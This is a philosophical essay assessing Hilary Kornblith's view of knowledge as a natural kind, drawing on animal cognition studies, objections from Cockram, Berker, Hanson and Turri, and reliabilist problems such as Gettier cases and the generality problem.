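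Many properties that explanations need do not correspond to natural kinds. A square peg will not go through a round hole of the same width because the peg is square and rigid. A description of every atom in the peg would obscure this, so the explanation needs to mention squareness. But square things are not a natural kind, and someone who has studied square pegs cannot predict much about square fields. On Boyd's account, Kornblith has to show both that researchers need to mention knowledge and that it belongs to a cluster with a mechanism behind it.

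We can also need several properties to explain an animal's success without needing their combination. A squirrel finds a nut because its belief is true, and squirrels keep finding nuts because their memories are reliable. A biologist could give both explanations without treating reliably produced true belief as a single thing. Kornblith can answer that the combination explains why the squirrel's success was not luck, which truth alone would not explain. This is the best reason to combine the properties, though a sceptic could say that the squirrel's reliable memory also explains why its success was not luck.

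### From natural kind to method

Even if knowledge is a natural kind, Horvath doubts that our concept of it works like our concepts of water and gold, and he points to two differences.

Before modern chemistry, people could be completely mistaken about the nature of water, which many took to be a basic element. Horvath thinks that analyses of knowledge differ because they do not face this risk of total error. Even after Gettier, for example, most epistemologists still thought that knowledge requires truth and belief.

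The other difference is that early investigators of water lacked the concepts needed to state the right answer. Nobody could have proposed that water is H2O without the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen. Philosophers who analyse knowledge do not seem to lack the concepts they need.

Kornblith's own theory somewhat supports Horvath. Two of its three parts, truth and belief, come from the traditional definition, and anyone who has trusted one witness more than another has some grasp of the third, reliability. Still, water may be the wrong comparison. People were never completely wrong about tigers, and long before genetics they knew that tigers breed with tigers and have cubs that resemble them. If "tiger" is a natural-kind term, a term can refer to a natural kind even if people could not be completely wrong about that kind, and Kornblith could say that "knowledge" is such a term.

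A further difficulty comes from the causal theory of reference. Suppose all the clear cases of knowledge had a brain protein in common. If "knowledge" referred to whatever kind the clear cases belong to, it might refer to the state of having this protein. Someone who had the protein and made a wild, false guess would then count as knowing. Almost nobody would accept this, because a belief seems to need some epistemic merit to count as knowledge, whatever its connection to the clear cases.

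Naturalists can repair the theory the same way they can answer the "qua" problem, by requiring the kind to explain something about the samples, such as how people manage to get things right. The drawback for Kornblith is that somebody then has to say what knowledge, as a kind, must explain, and this seems to require some reflection on the concept.

### Cockram's three objections

Cockram thinks that Boyd's account is too weak to support Kornblith's rejection of conceptual analysis. He reconstructs the argument as follows:

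- (A) If a term refers to a projectable homeostatic cluster, it refers to a natural kind.
- (B) "Knowledge" refers to such a cluster.
- (C) So "knowledge" refers to a natural kind.
- (D) Investigators find out empirically what a natural-kind term refers to, by studying the kind's essence in the actual world.
- (E) If they have to find this out empirically, a priori analysis cannot reveal it.

It follows that people cannot learn what knowledge is by a priori analysis alone. Cockram thinks (A) to (C) do not establish this conclusion, because the members of a cluster might share a causal role without sharing a physical structure. They would then form a functional kind, and Cockram thinks people can learn what belongs to a functional kind by analysing the description of its role. He concludes that Kornblith needs (D), which he reads as identifying knowledge with a single physical kind, much as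 chemists identify water with H2O.

Cockram's objection from multiple realizability targets (D), and with it the claim that "knowledge" refers to a natural kind. It adapts Hilary Putnam's argument about pain. If pain were a single physical brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state when in pain, although their brains are very different. Cockram thinks it is just as unlikely that all animals that know things share one physical state.

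This is a good argument against reductionism, but Kornblith already rejected reductionism in his reply to Bealer, and he denies that beliefs have to form a single physical kind. Biologists also use many functional kinds. *Natural Kinds and Concepts* gives the example of predators, which differ greatly in their anatomy, physiology and behaviour. It argues that many natural kinds in biology are heterogeneous, although philosophers usually take such variety to rule out a natural kind.

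In his review of Kornblith's book, Paul Roth raises a related objection that does not depend on reductionism. Chemists have a theory of which properties of water are responsible for the others and how they interact, but Roth says there is no comparable theory of reliable systems. An owl's hearing and a squirrel's memory may both be reliable, but people learn this by seeing how often they succeed, and the two share no known structure. Kornblith can appeal to selection instead of a shared structure, provided that selection explains the reliability in each case. It is less clear that this would be as informative as the theory of water.

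Cockram's objection from psychological explanation also targets (D). He borrows an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anybody who knows that she wants help and that she believes 911 is the emergency number can predict that she will dial another 1. The prediction works however she learned the number and whatever muscles she uses. A purely physical description of her brain and body would miss this generalization, because people who share her belief and desire may have little in common physically. Cockram thinks that Kornblith must either identify knowledge with a physical kind and lose generalizations like this one, or not do so and lose his reason for rejecting conceptual analysis.

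Kornblith already refuses to identify knowledge with a physical kind, and he can deny that he loses anything by this. A kind can be functional without its function being obvious from the concept. People had a concept of the heart for thousands of years, and some thought it was the organ of thought, before William Harvey showed in the seventeenth century that it pumps blood around the body in a circuit. But anyone who has the concept of a predator already knows that predators eat other animals, and ecologists have mainly discovered what follows from this, such as how predators affect the numbers of their prey. If knowledge is like the heart, Kornblith needs science to find out what it is, but if it is like predation, conceptual analysis may be enough for that, and the science will be about its causes and effects.

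Cockram's starting-points objection grants, for the sake of argument, that knowledge is a natural kind, and attacks the way Kornblith gathers his first samples. Knowledge has no colour or shape, so nobody can point to it as a collector points to a rock. Cockram infers that Kornblith must use a priori intuitions about hypothetical cases to identify it. But Kornblith's method treats such intuitions as unreliable guides to natural kinds, so his theory would be no better justified than his opponents' theories. Cockram thinks the method would then rule out every account of knowledge, which amounts to scepticism.

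But scientists often study things they cannot point to. Gregor Mendel worked out how peas inherit their traits without seeing a gene, because he could see its effects on the plants. Similarly, people can see a woman walk straight to the drawer where she keeps her passport and judge that she knows where it is. Kornblith can answer, as he answered Bealer, that such judgements are empirical. They only have to be right often enough to start an investigation. Cockram is right that people disagree more about knowledge than about water, but most of that disagreement concerns unusual cases, which Kornblith does not need in order to begin.

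### Looser notions of a kind

Kornblith could avoid some of these difficulties by adopting a less demanding account of natural kinds. Boyd (1991) remarks that recent philosophy of science had treated all but the most clearly arbitrary kinds as natural. Some accounts of kinds in cognitive science allow social categories and artefacts as well as chemicals and species. They require the properties in a cluster to be causally connected in some way, but not to maintain one another. On this approach, a category is arbitrary if its members share nothing beyond the property that defines it. The category of things that are both round and green is an example, since unripe oranges and some tennis balls have little else in common.

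Knowledge has a better chance of meeting this standard. Kornblith would no longer have to show that truth and reliability sustain each other, only that reliably produced true beliefs share further features. One such feature may be persistence. A woman who saw her keys fall behind the sofa will probably keep looking if she does not feel them at once, whereas someone who only guessed they were there may soon give up. But people can be just as stubborn about beliefs they formed unreliably, so it would take research to show whether this difference comes from reliability or from confidence.

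A looser standard also makes it easier for rival versions of knowledge to count as natural kinds. Some researchers think that memory in general is too mixed to be a kind, but that memory for events and memory for facts may each be one. Knowledge could divide in the same way if, as *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* argues, many successful theories use a notion of knowledge that differs from the reliabilist one. If Kornblith stopped requiring a homeostatic mechanism for his own version of knowledge, he could not dismiss the others simply because they lack one.

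A loose account of natural kinds would do more harm to his argument about method. In many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in their life expectancy and political views, so the category of unmarried men is not arbitrary. It supports predictions, and on a loose account it may well be a natural kind. But anybody who understands the words already knows what an unmarried man is, and studying thousands of them would not reveal a hidden nature that corrects the definition. If knowledge is a kind only in this sense, scientists may learn a great deal about the people and animals that have it, but conceptual analysis remains a perfectly good way to find out what knowledge is.

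## The argument from animal behaviour

Kornblith's evidence that knowledge is a natural kind comes from cognitive ethology, which explains animal behaviour by mental states such as belief and knowledge. In the second chapter of his book, he argues that animals have internal states that carry information about their surroundings, that some of these states are beliefs, and that biologists have to count some of those beliefs as knowledge. The third claim matters most, because people who reject reliabilism can accept the first two.

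### From behaviour to belief

Ethologists routinely write that animals hide from predators, spot them or drive them off. One of Kornblith's examples is Bernd Heinrich's account of pairs of ravens in Mongolia that rob ospreys. One raven distracts the bird on the nest while the other takes an egg. "Distract" is an intentional description because it describes an action by what the animal is trying to bring about. Kornblith accepts that this way of talking proves nothing by itself. Hanson (2010) points out in *The Epistemological Significance of Reflective Access* that people also complain that a printer doesn't want to print, though nobody thinks printers have desires.

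He argues that ethologists have no other way to describe the behaviour. A raven might distract an osprey by calling, by landing beside the nest or by pulling her tail, and these movements have little in common physically. The same movement can also serve different purposes, as running may be flight, pursuit or play. Someone who recorded only how the animals moved their limbs could not state the generalization that ravens distract nesting birds before they steal from them.

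Animals also have needs they can meet only by registering things such as where food is and whether a predator is near. Plants respond to their surroundings too, so Kornblith has to say why ravens have beliefs and seedlings do not. In a passage quoted in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, he asks whether a lower-level explanation, such as a chemical one, would do instead. A seedling bends towards the light because a hormone makes the cells on its shaded side grow longer, and mentioning information would not improve this explanation. Nobody has a comparable explanation of the ravens' theft.

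An animal's needs and its information about its surroundings together guide its behaviour, much as a person's desires and beliefs do. A raven that has noticed an unguarded egg might eat it if hungry, hide it if not, or leave it alone if a rival is nearby. Kornblith thinks this is enough for the raven to have beliefs, whether or not it has a language or can give reasons for them.

Some scientists worry that such descriptions are anthropomorphic. The psychologist Clive Wynne accepts that most modern ethologists guard against this, but still fears that they import everyday ideas about the mind that have no scientific value. Kornblith answers that crediting animals with too little is as much a mistake as crediting them with too much, and that researchers can test each description. He gives an example of a description that credited animals with too much and failed when tested.

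### What young chimpanzees know about seeing

Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) trained seven young chimpanzees to beg for food from a person, then let them choose between two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees begged from a person who faced them rather than one whose back was turned, and they also followed people's gaze, which suggested that they understood seeing. But they begged about as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from one holding a bucket beside her head, and they did no better when one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that the chimpanzees were probably responding to cues such as the front of a body and had no idea of what another person could see.

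A sceptic could take this as a reason to doubt the whole field, since the ravens' behaviour might also turn out to have a simpler explanation when somebody tests it properly. Kornblith replies that the experiment refuted one hypothesis about what chimpanzees understand and did not show that they lack other mental states. Similarly, a child who cannot do long division may still have beliefs about numbers. Povinelli and Eddy's own explanation assumes that chimpanzees want food, expect begging to produce it and can tell a front from a back.

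This is a good reply in defence of attributing beliefs to animals, but it helps less with knowledge, because the experiment also showed how easily observers credit animals with more than the evidence supports. If ethologists say that an animal knows something, we still have to ask what evidence there is for knowledge beyond the evidence for belief.

### From belief to knowledge

For this step, Kornblith relies mainly on Carolyn Ristau's research on piping plovers, small birds that nest on open beaches. When a predator approaches, a parent may leave the nest and flutter along the sand as if it had a broken wing, then fly off once the predator has followed it far enough. Ristau had people walk towards nests and recorded what the birds did. The birds nearly always moved in a direction that would lead the intruder away from the nest. They also watched the intruder, and if the intruder did not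 follow, they often came back and tried again.

In another of her experiments, some people walked up to a nest and searched around it, while others, dressed differently, walked past and ignored it. When the same people later passed at a distance, the plovers reacted more strongly to those who had threatened the nest. Ristau concluded that the birds use the display to lead intruders away, and that it is not a fixed reflex.

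His other main source is a paper by Louis Herman and Palmer Morrel-Samuels, which draws on a long project in Hawaii. Trainers there taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one made of sounds and the other of gestures. The dolphins could carry out new instructions, and they responded to word order. The same three gestures could tell a dolphin to take a surfboard to a person or a person to a surfboard, depending on their order. Herman and Morrel-Samuels argued that dolphins understand much more than they can express, and that their capacities for understanding help them acquire the knowledge they need, such as the layout of their home range and which animals are prey.

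Kornblith thinks belief is enough to explain what one animal does on one occasion. When a plover sees a fox on the beach, she believes a predator is near and wants to protect her eggs, so she flutters away to lure it from the nest. She would do the same if she had mistaken a harmless dog for a fox. The truth of her belief affects only whether the display does any good, and a lucky true belief would save the eggs just as well as knowledge.

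Biologists also want to know why plovers can spot predators at all. Suppose that ten foxes pass each nest in a season. Some plovers notice nine of them, while others notice four and wrongly believe the beach is safe the other six times. The poor spotters also form true beliefs, and save their eggs those four times. But the good spotters raise more chicks, which inherit their eyesight, until nearly all plovers are good at spotting foxes. A biologist who mentioned only that plovers formed true beliefs would leave out how regularly they formed them, which is the difference between the two groups.

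Kornblith says that to explain how plovers manage to protect their nests, we must refer to a stable capacity for producing true beliefs. These beliefs are "not merely accidentally true", he writes, because the capacity is attuned to the birds' environment. He concludes that they are reliably produced, and that ethologists' notion of knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

Hanson finds this hard to reconcile with Kornblith's sources. Herman and Morrel-Samuels write about what an individual dolphin knows, and their paper never mentions belief. The idea that knowledge matters only in explaining a whole species is Kornblith's own. Hanson also thinks he has the explanation backwards. Epistemologists normally say that an animal has knowledge because it has certain capacities, whereas Kornblith says we need knowledge to explain why the animal has those capacities.

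A comparison with flight answers the second complaint. Wings enable birds to fly, and birds have wings today partly because flying helped their ancestors to survive. In the same way, good eyesight lets today's plovers know where the foxes are, and they have good eyesight partly because such knowledge helped earlier plovers. The explanation is not circular, because the knowledge that helps explain their eyesight belonged to earlier generations.

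### The inference to reliabilism

Selim Berker's handout, *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions*, sets out the argument as four premises and a conclusion. Berker worked from an article that Kornblith published in 1999, but the argument in the book is very similar:

1. Ristau, and Herman and Morrel-Samuels, attribute knowledge to animals when they explain the animals' behaviour and why it helps the species.
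2. Their explanations are the best available.
3. The explanations require the animals to have knowledge and not some other mental state.
4. The explanations require knowledge to be reliably produced true belief.
5. So knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

The dolphin research supports the first premise better than the plover research does. Herman and Morrel-Samuels write about knowledge, but Ristau mainly asked whether plovers act on purpose, which she could answer by finding out what the birds wanted and believed.

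Paul Roth questions the second premise in his review of Kornblith. He asks what anyone gains by saying that the ravens knew or believed something. Nobody predicted the theft from such a claim, he says, and the most anyone could have predicted is that ravens near eggs will try to take them. This is a fair criticism of a single anecdote, but Ristau's experiments are better evidence. If plovers want to lead intruders away, we should expect them to check whether the intruder is following and to try again if not. We would not expect this from a fixed reflex. Her results therefore support explanations in terms of belief and desire, though they do not show that those explanations also need to mention knowledge.

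Berker thinks Kornblith defends the third premise mainly by appealing to authority, since Kornblith's evidence is that ethologists use the word "knowledge". Scientists often use the word loosely. Neuroscientists who study semantic memory, the part of memory that stores general information, call its contents knowledge. One list of these contents, quoted in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, includes opinions and beliefs. Some opinions are false, but nobody would conclude from the list that people can know falsehoods.

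The fourth premise is the most contentious, and Berker says that Kornblith barely argues for it. Kornblith moves quickly from beliefs that are not true by accident to beliefs that are reliably produced. But other things can also keep a belief from being true by accident. The believer might have good reasons for it, or the fact itself might have caused it, as when a fox causes a plover to believe a fox is there. Kornblith can explain why ethologists should prefer reliability. Plovers cannot produce reasons, and a causal link that worked only once would not help the next generation. This supports the claim that plovers need a reliable capacity, but it doesn't connect that capacity with the word "knowledge".

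Even if all four premises are true, they concern only the knowledge that these researchers attribute to animals. Human knowledge might be a different kind that requires something more. Berker also remarks that Kornblith seems to defend the third and fourth premises from the armchair, which is awkward because Kornblith wants to replace armchair methods.

### Does the word "knowledge" add anything?

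Berker points out that the third and fourth premises are in tension. If an explanation works because animals have reliably produced true beliefs, we don't need to call those beliefs knowledge. Hanson similarly points out that a biologist could say the dolphins flourish because they consistently form true beliefs, without mentioning knowledge.

One can test this by inventing a term, "tracking", for having a reliably produced true belief, and substituting it wherever an ethologist uses "knowing". Every explanation and prediction still holds. A philosopher might think that knowing something requires being able to give reasons for it. She could accept all of Ristau's results and agree that plovers track foxes, but still deny that plovers know where the foxes are, and no further observation of plovers would prove her wrong.

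Kornblith's best reply is a comparison with water. If we replace "water" with "H2O" in an explanation of why lakes freeze from the top down, the explanation is just as good. That doesn't show that water explains nothing, because water is H2O. Likewise, if knowledge is reliably produced true belief, then whatever one explains, the other explains too. A critic who says that animal behaviour is explained by reliably produced true belief and not by knowledge has already assumed that they are different things.

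The reply is correct, but it shows only that Kornblith's identification is consistent with the animal research. He still needs a reason to accept it. Ordinary examples of human knowledge cannot provide one, because they fit most of the rival theories too. He therefore turned to animals to find out which theory explains something.

If a plover's belief about a fox is a clear case of knowledge, most rival accounts that require reasons are wrong, because the plover has no reasons to give. But philosophers who require reasons dispute that it is a clear case. Ristau's experiments cannot settle this, because they show how plovers behave, not which of their states count as knowledge.

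Kornblith could appeal to most people's willingness to say that animals know things. Bishop (2024), in *Hilary Kornblith's Scientific Epistemology*, a review of Kornblith's later book, gives the example of children who come to the table when the dinner bell rings and a dog that runs to its dish. In both cases, the natural explanation is that they know the bell means dinner. Kornblith allows intuitions to pick out the first samples, so he can start with examples like this. But his theory then depends as much on the ordinary habit of saying that animals know things as it does on ethology.

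It would be riskier for Kornblith to rely on scientists' use of the word. In physics, "work" means roughly force multiplied by the distance something moves, and physicists could hardly manage without the idea. A man who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it in this sense, although he would be right to call it hard work. Physicists have borrowed the word for something else, rather than discovered that everyone else was mistaken about work. Kornblith needs to show that ethologists have not done the same with "knowledge", because in *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* he maintains that reliably produced true belief is what people have been talking about all along.

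Some evidence suggests that ordinary speakers pay little attention to reliability when they judge whether someone knows something. Turri (2016), in *Virtue Epistemology and Abilism on Knowledge*, describes an experiment about Alvin, whose wife tells him in the morning to stop at the dry cleaners. He stops there on his way home. Participants read the same story, except that some were told Alvin's memory was very reliable and others that it was very unreliable. In the first group, 88 per cent said Alvin knew that he should stop at the dry cleaners, compared with 86 per cent in the second group, who agreed that he was unreliable.

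This does not refute Kornblith, since on the causal theory of reference speakers can overlook what unites a kind. But if Alvin's belief comes from an unreliable memory, Kornblith has to say that the participants were wrong about a simple, everyday case. A rock collector can throw out a few misplaced stones, but if she had to throw out a whole class of stones that nearly everyone agreed belonged, she might wonder whether she was still investigating the same thing.

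As with the squirrels, a biologist can mention reliable capacities and true beliefs separately, so a single word for the combination is worth having only if it supports generalizations of its own. Kornblith can offer at least one: a plover that knows there is a fox nearby will probably be right about the next fox too, whereas a lucky guess is no evidence that she will be right again. But a biologist who knows that the plover's eyesight is good can predict this without asking whether any particular belief is knowledge. Hanson adds that it seems to matter very little whether a cat knows its food is in the bowl or merely believes it truly, since the cat gets the food either way. She thinks the difference matters more to humans, who often go on investigating until they know. If so, it is odd to look to animals to find out why knowledge is important.

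Hanson suggests that a weaker claim would be enough for Kornblith. To show that conceptual analysis is not enough, he needs only some truths about knowledge that do not follow from the concept, such as how animals acquire knowledge and what they use it for. There could be such truths even if knowledge were not a natural kind. The weaker claim would still justify his interest in ethology, but it would leave conceptual analysis a larger role in the study of knowledge than he wants it to have.

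### Does selection favour true belief?

Kornblith's explanation of the plovers' eyesight assumes that selection favours capacities that mostly produce true beliefs. In a 1985 essay quoted by Cockram, he endorsed Quine's remark that there is "some encouragement in Darwin", arguing that creatures whose beliefs are badly wrong tend to die before they reproduce. The imaginary rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox shows how the assumption could fail, since its beliefs about foxes are mostly false but could still help it survive.

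Some real birds behave much like the rabbit. Turri cites an ornithologist's study of willow tits in which over 80 per cent of predator alarm calls were false. The ornithologist concluded that evolution had favoured a low threshold for raising the alarm because it improves survival in the long run. Turri infers that a capacity can guide behaviour and spread through a species without being reliable, so long as its successes are valuable enough. He therefore proposes that knowledge is an accurate representation produced by a cognitive ability, whether or not the ability is reliable.

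An alarm call is not the same thing as a belief, and a nervous bird may call when it only suspects a hawk. But suppose, to keep things simple, that the tits call exactly when they believe there is a hawk. It then makes a great difference how one measures reliability. Imagine that 1,000 birds fly over and 20 of them are hawks. A tit calls at all 20 hawks and at 80 harmless birds, and correctly ignores the other 900. Of its 100 alarms, 80 are false, so its beliefs that there is a hawk are right only 20 per cent of the time. If one also counts its beliefs that there is no hawk, it is right 920 times out of 1,000. (The problem of deciding which process to measure is known as the generality problem.)

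The second figure looks better for Kornblith, but a tit that never noticed any hawks would score higher still. It would be right about all 980 harmless birds, and so 98 per cent of the time, but one of the 20 hawks would eat it. Selection therefore favours the tit with the lower overall score. Detecting hawks when they are there, without too many false alarms, helps a tit to survive, and this is not the same as having mostly true beliefs on either measure.

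Dan Sperber's *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001) accepts that a bias towards excessive caution or overconfidence may sometimes be useful, but treats such cases as marginal and expects an evolved cognitive system to produce mostly true beliefs. This is plausible for a squirrel's memory of where it buried its nuts, because digging in the wrong place achieves nothing. It is less obviously true of predator detection, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and Kornblith's plovers are detecting predators. Ristau's finding that plovers distinguish threatening people from harmless ones gives Kornblith some support. False alarms also harm a plover, because she has to leave her eggs each time she leads a passer-by down the beach.

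Turri also argues more generally that knowledge can be unreliable. A one-year-old's first steps are an achievement even though she usually falls over, and he thinks knowledge could be an achievement of the same sort. *Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to Turri, argues that his theoretical arguments fail and that knowledge requires reliability. Even if this is right, Kornblith still has to derive the requirement from the explanation of animal behaviour, and the willow tit case suggests that such an explanation may not supply it.

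In his later book, Kornblith proposes that a process has to be reliable enough for the species to survive in its environment. Willow tits could then have knowledge, since their alarms have been reliable enough for them to survive. Bishop points out that if a species has survived for a long time, all of its belief-forming mechanisms have been reliable enough for it to survive, so every true belief its members have would count as knowledge. The standard would no longer separate knowledge from lucky true belief, which was the reason for requiring reliability. Bishop is not sure the problem has a solution.

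### Animals that track what others know

An animal can know things without knowing that other animals do. A plover, for example, may know where a fox is without knowing whether the fox has noticed her nest. Kornblith's argument requires only that animals have knowledge, whereas Povinelli and Eddy asked whether chimpanzees attribute something similar to others. Later research has found more evidence that they do.

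In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food. Their main result, as Foster (2026) describes it in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Mindreading*, was that subordinates tended to go for food that the dominant could not see and to avoid food that the dominant could see through a transparent barrier. They seemed to take account of their rival's view. Competing with another chimpanzee may be a more natural task than choosing between people with buckets.

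Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye (2025) tested whether apes would help a partner who lacked information. A person hid a treat under one of several cups in front of a bonobo. The bonobo's human partner, who would hand over the treat if he found it, either watched or had his view blocked. The three bonobos tested pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner had not seen where the treat went. They apparently kept track of whether he knew where it was and tried to show him when he didn't.

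In "Knowledge before belief" (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. They reported that monkeys and apes succeed on many tasks that require tracking knowledge but not on comparable tasks about belief, that children can represent knowledge earlier than belief, and that adults judge what someone knows faster than what someone believes. They suggested that representing others' knowledge is mainly useful for learning from them about the world.

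The journal published the article with several dozen replies. In one of them, *Do knowledge representations facilitate learning under epistemic uncertainty?*, Handley-Miner and Young (2021) doubt that existing experiments can properly test the suggestion about learning. They think future studies should reproduce the uncertainty of ordinary life, where people are often unsure what they and others know.

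Foster accepts that animals may have evolved to track what others know before they evolved to track what others believe, but denies that tracking knowledge began as a single general ability. Western scrub jays steal one another's hidden food. They wait to hide their own until a potential thief leaves or looks away, and may move it later if one was watching, so they seem to track who knows where the food is. There is no evidence that they track whether another bird knows why something happens, and they have no obvious use for this ability. Ring-tailed lemurs take account of what others can see but not what they can hear, while rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees take account of both. Foster expects evolution to produce narrow abilities like these, and thinks that humans may be the only animals that track knowledge in general.

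This research helps Kornblith in one way, by showing that "knowledge" is not just a loose synonym for "belief" here, since researchers get different results when they test for the two. But to explain an ape's behaviour, they need only the ape's representation of knowledge, just as a psychologist explaining why a child hangs up a stocking has to mention what the child thinks about Father Christmas but doesn't have to suppose that he exists.

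Bricker, in *True belief about knowledge*, uses a similar worry to challenge the view that facts about knowledge are independent of minds. Humans and other primates evolved capacities for representing knowledge, but he argues that these capacities would have evolved whether or not there were any such facts, probably as a by-product of limits on how much primate brains can process. If so, primates' natural tendency to divide others into knowers and non-knowers is poor evidence that knowledge is a real kind.

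Kornblith could answer that the subordinate chimpanzee benefits from this division only because it matches a real difference between its rivals. A dominant who has seen the food is more likely to take it. This shows that informed and uninformed animals differ, but not that the difference consists in reliably produced true belief. A chimpanzee that kept track only of what its rival had seen would do just as well in these experiments.

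In a study by Daniel Horschler and colleagues (2019), rhesus monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. If nothing else happened, the monkeys seemed to expect her to reach into the correct box. But if the fruit came out and went back into the same box while her view was blocked, they no longer seemed to expect her to reach into either box in particular. Her belief about where the fruit was would still have been true, and she would have formed it by eyesight and memory, which are normally reliable. On the simplest version of reliabilism she would still know where it was, but the monkeys did not seem to treat her as if she did.

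## Luck, reliability and the obligation to believe well

In the experiment with the boxes, the woman's belief about the fruit stayed true only because the fruit happened to go back where it came from. Reliabilism has trouble with this kind of luck because a reliable process can produce a belief that is true by accident. Critics also object that nobody can say how reliable a process is without first deciding which process to measure. They add that a theory drawn from animal behaviour cannot explain why people ought to believe what is true.

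### Reliable beliefs that are true by luck

Smith, the job applicant in Gettier's story, meets Kornblith's definition of a knower. He believes, correctly, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he reached this belief by trusting the company's president, counting some coins and making a valid deduction. Company presidents are usually right about whom they will hire, adults usually count ten coins correctly, and a valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Smith's true belief therefore comes from a reliable process, yet almost every epistemologist thinks it is not knowledge.

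Many reliabilists add a condition to exclude such cases. *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016) adds "an appropriate anti-Gettier condition" to truth, belief and a reliable process, but doesn't specify the condition. Kornblith's definition has no such condition. Roth's review of Kornblith quotes him as writing that knowledge "requires" reliably produced true belief. This might mean only that such belief is necessary for knowledge, in which case Kornblith has not yet said what knowledge is.

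Gettier cases also reveal a gap in the argument from animal behaviour, where Kornblith treats "not accidentally true" and "reliably produced" as more or less the same. Suppose a plover with excellent eyesight mistakes driftwood for a fox, while a real fox is hiding behind the next dune. She flutters away and the fox follows her. Her belief that there is a fox nearby came from a reliable capacity, but it was true by accident.

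A naturalist could close this gap without consulting intuitions. Plovers have kept their good eyesight because of the many times a bird thought she saw a fox and was right. Coincidences involving driftwood are too rare to have made a difference. A naturalist could therefore say that a plover knows there is a fox nearby only if her eyesight explains why she is right. Smith would not know either, since his evidence about Jones does not explain why he is right. This repair is reasonable, but biologists have little use for it, because the eggs survive whether the plover saw a fox or some driftwood.

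### Fake barns and normal environments

The repair does not help with a case that Goldman made famous in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn, unaware that the district is full of façades that look just like barns from the road and that this is the only real barn for miles. His eyesight does explain why he is right, since he sees the barn in good light. Goldman concluded that Henry does not know it is a barn, because he could not have told it from a façade, and many epistemologists agreed.

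What reliabilism implies about Henry depends on where one measures reliability. In his review of Kornblith's later book, Bishop writes that vision depends on assumptions about the world, such as that objects do not usually grow or shrink on their own. When an object's image expands on the retina, the visual system treats the object as coming closer. On a road this produces true beliefs, but in a cinema it makes a spaceship seem to fly towards the audience.

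Suppose, using invented figures, that Henry's district has 1 barn and 19 façades, while the whole country has 9,981 barns and only those same 19 façades. If Henry takes everything that looks like a barn for a barn, he will be right 5 per cent of the time in the district and 99.8 per cent of the time in the country. He therefore lacks knowledge if we measure his reliability across the district, but has it if we measure across the country.

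Kornblith seems to favour the wider measure, since he judges rules of inference by their success in the environments where people live. Façades are rare in those environments, so by that measure Henry's eyesight is reliable and he knows that he is looking at a barn.

However, biologists sometimes need the narrower measure. Sea turtle hatchlings head for the brightest part of the horizon. Suppose turtles nest on a coast with ten artificially lit beaches, nine with hotels behind them and one with a bright pier over the water. A hatchling on the tenth beach crawls towards the pier and reaches the sea. A biologist explaining why turtles have this capacity would consider the dark beaches where it evolved and where it is reliable. A biologist predicting how many hatchlings will survive on this coast would need to know that it now fails on nine beaches out of ten. We therefore cannot use biology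 to choose the environment until we have decided what we want to explain or predict.

Measuring reliability in a very small environment would not get rid of Gettier cases. James mistakes a robot for a dog and therefore believes that there is a dog in the field. A real dog is asleep there, out of sight, so if we consider only that field on that afternoon, his belief will be true every time he looks. James counts as more reliable by this narrower measure, but he still seems not to know.

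### Can a naturalist ignore these intuitions?

In another case Bishop describes, Sam has a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so she concludes that it will lose, and it does. Her reasoning would be right 999,999 times in a million, so Kornblith's theory seems to imply that she knew. Many epistemologists would say she did not, though Bishop does not share their intuition. Bishop explains that Kornblith ignores such counterexamples because he takes knowledge to be a scientific category, which has to explain things but need not match common sense.

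Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, recalls a precedent from zoology described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with a narrower one that leaves out whales and seals, because the narrower concept let them state more general truths. Protesting that whales are obviously fish would not have given them a reason to change their minds.

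Kornblith loses little by treating the fake-barn case this way. He thinks an intuition should be widely shared if it is to count for much, and epistemologists disagree more about Henry in this case than about Smith in Gettier's. *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing* (2018) also finds an ambiguity in the story itself.

Kornblith has less excuse for ignoring the intuition about Smith, which nearly all epistemologists share. By excluding whales from the fish, zoologists gained generalizations such as that fish breathe with gills. It is hard to name a generalization gained by counting Smith as a knower. Kornblith could say that Smith will probably be right about the next job, but that follows from Smith's good judgement, whether or not Smith knew this time. A theory can overrule an intuition about knowledge once there is good reason to think the theory is about knowledge, but the animal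 research alone does not provide that reason.

### The generality problem

A willow tit looks reliable or unreliable depending on which of its beliefs one counts. The same difficulty arises for every belief. Only a type of process can have a success rate, because the particular process that produces a belief happens just once. But each particular process belongs to many types, some of which may be reliable while others are not. The generality problem is how to say which type determines whether the belief was reliably produced.

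In an example from Bishop's review, a traveller sees her first marine iguana, which sneezes on her leg, and she infers that marine iguanas can squirt fluid from their noses. People readily generalise from one observation in a case like this, but somebody who sees Barack Obama on a first visit to Heathrow does not expect to see him there every time. Suppose Rosa is hastier than most people and generalises from single observations about restaurants and trains as readily as about animals. The figures below are invented.

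| Type of process | Beliefs formed | True beliefs | Reliability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generalising from one observation | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |
| Generalising from one observation about how a kind of animal behaves | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Generalising from that iguana's sneeze on that morning | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If knowledge requires a process that is right at least 80 per cent of the time, then according to the second row, but not the first, Rosa knows that marine iguanas squirt fluid. The third row shows what Olsson, following Richard Feldman, calls the single-case problem. If a type is so narrow that it occurs only once, any true belief, even a lucky guess, comes from a perfectly reliable process. Very broad types have the opposite defect, the no-distinction problem, as in the first row, which groups Rosa's sensible conclusion about iguanas with her silly ones about trains.

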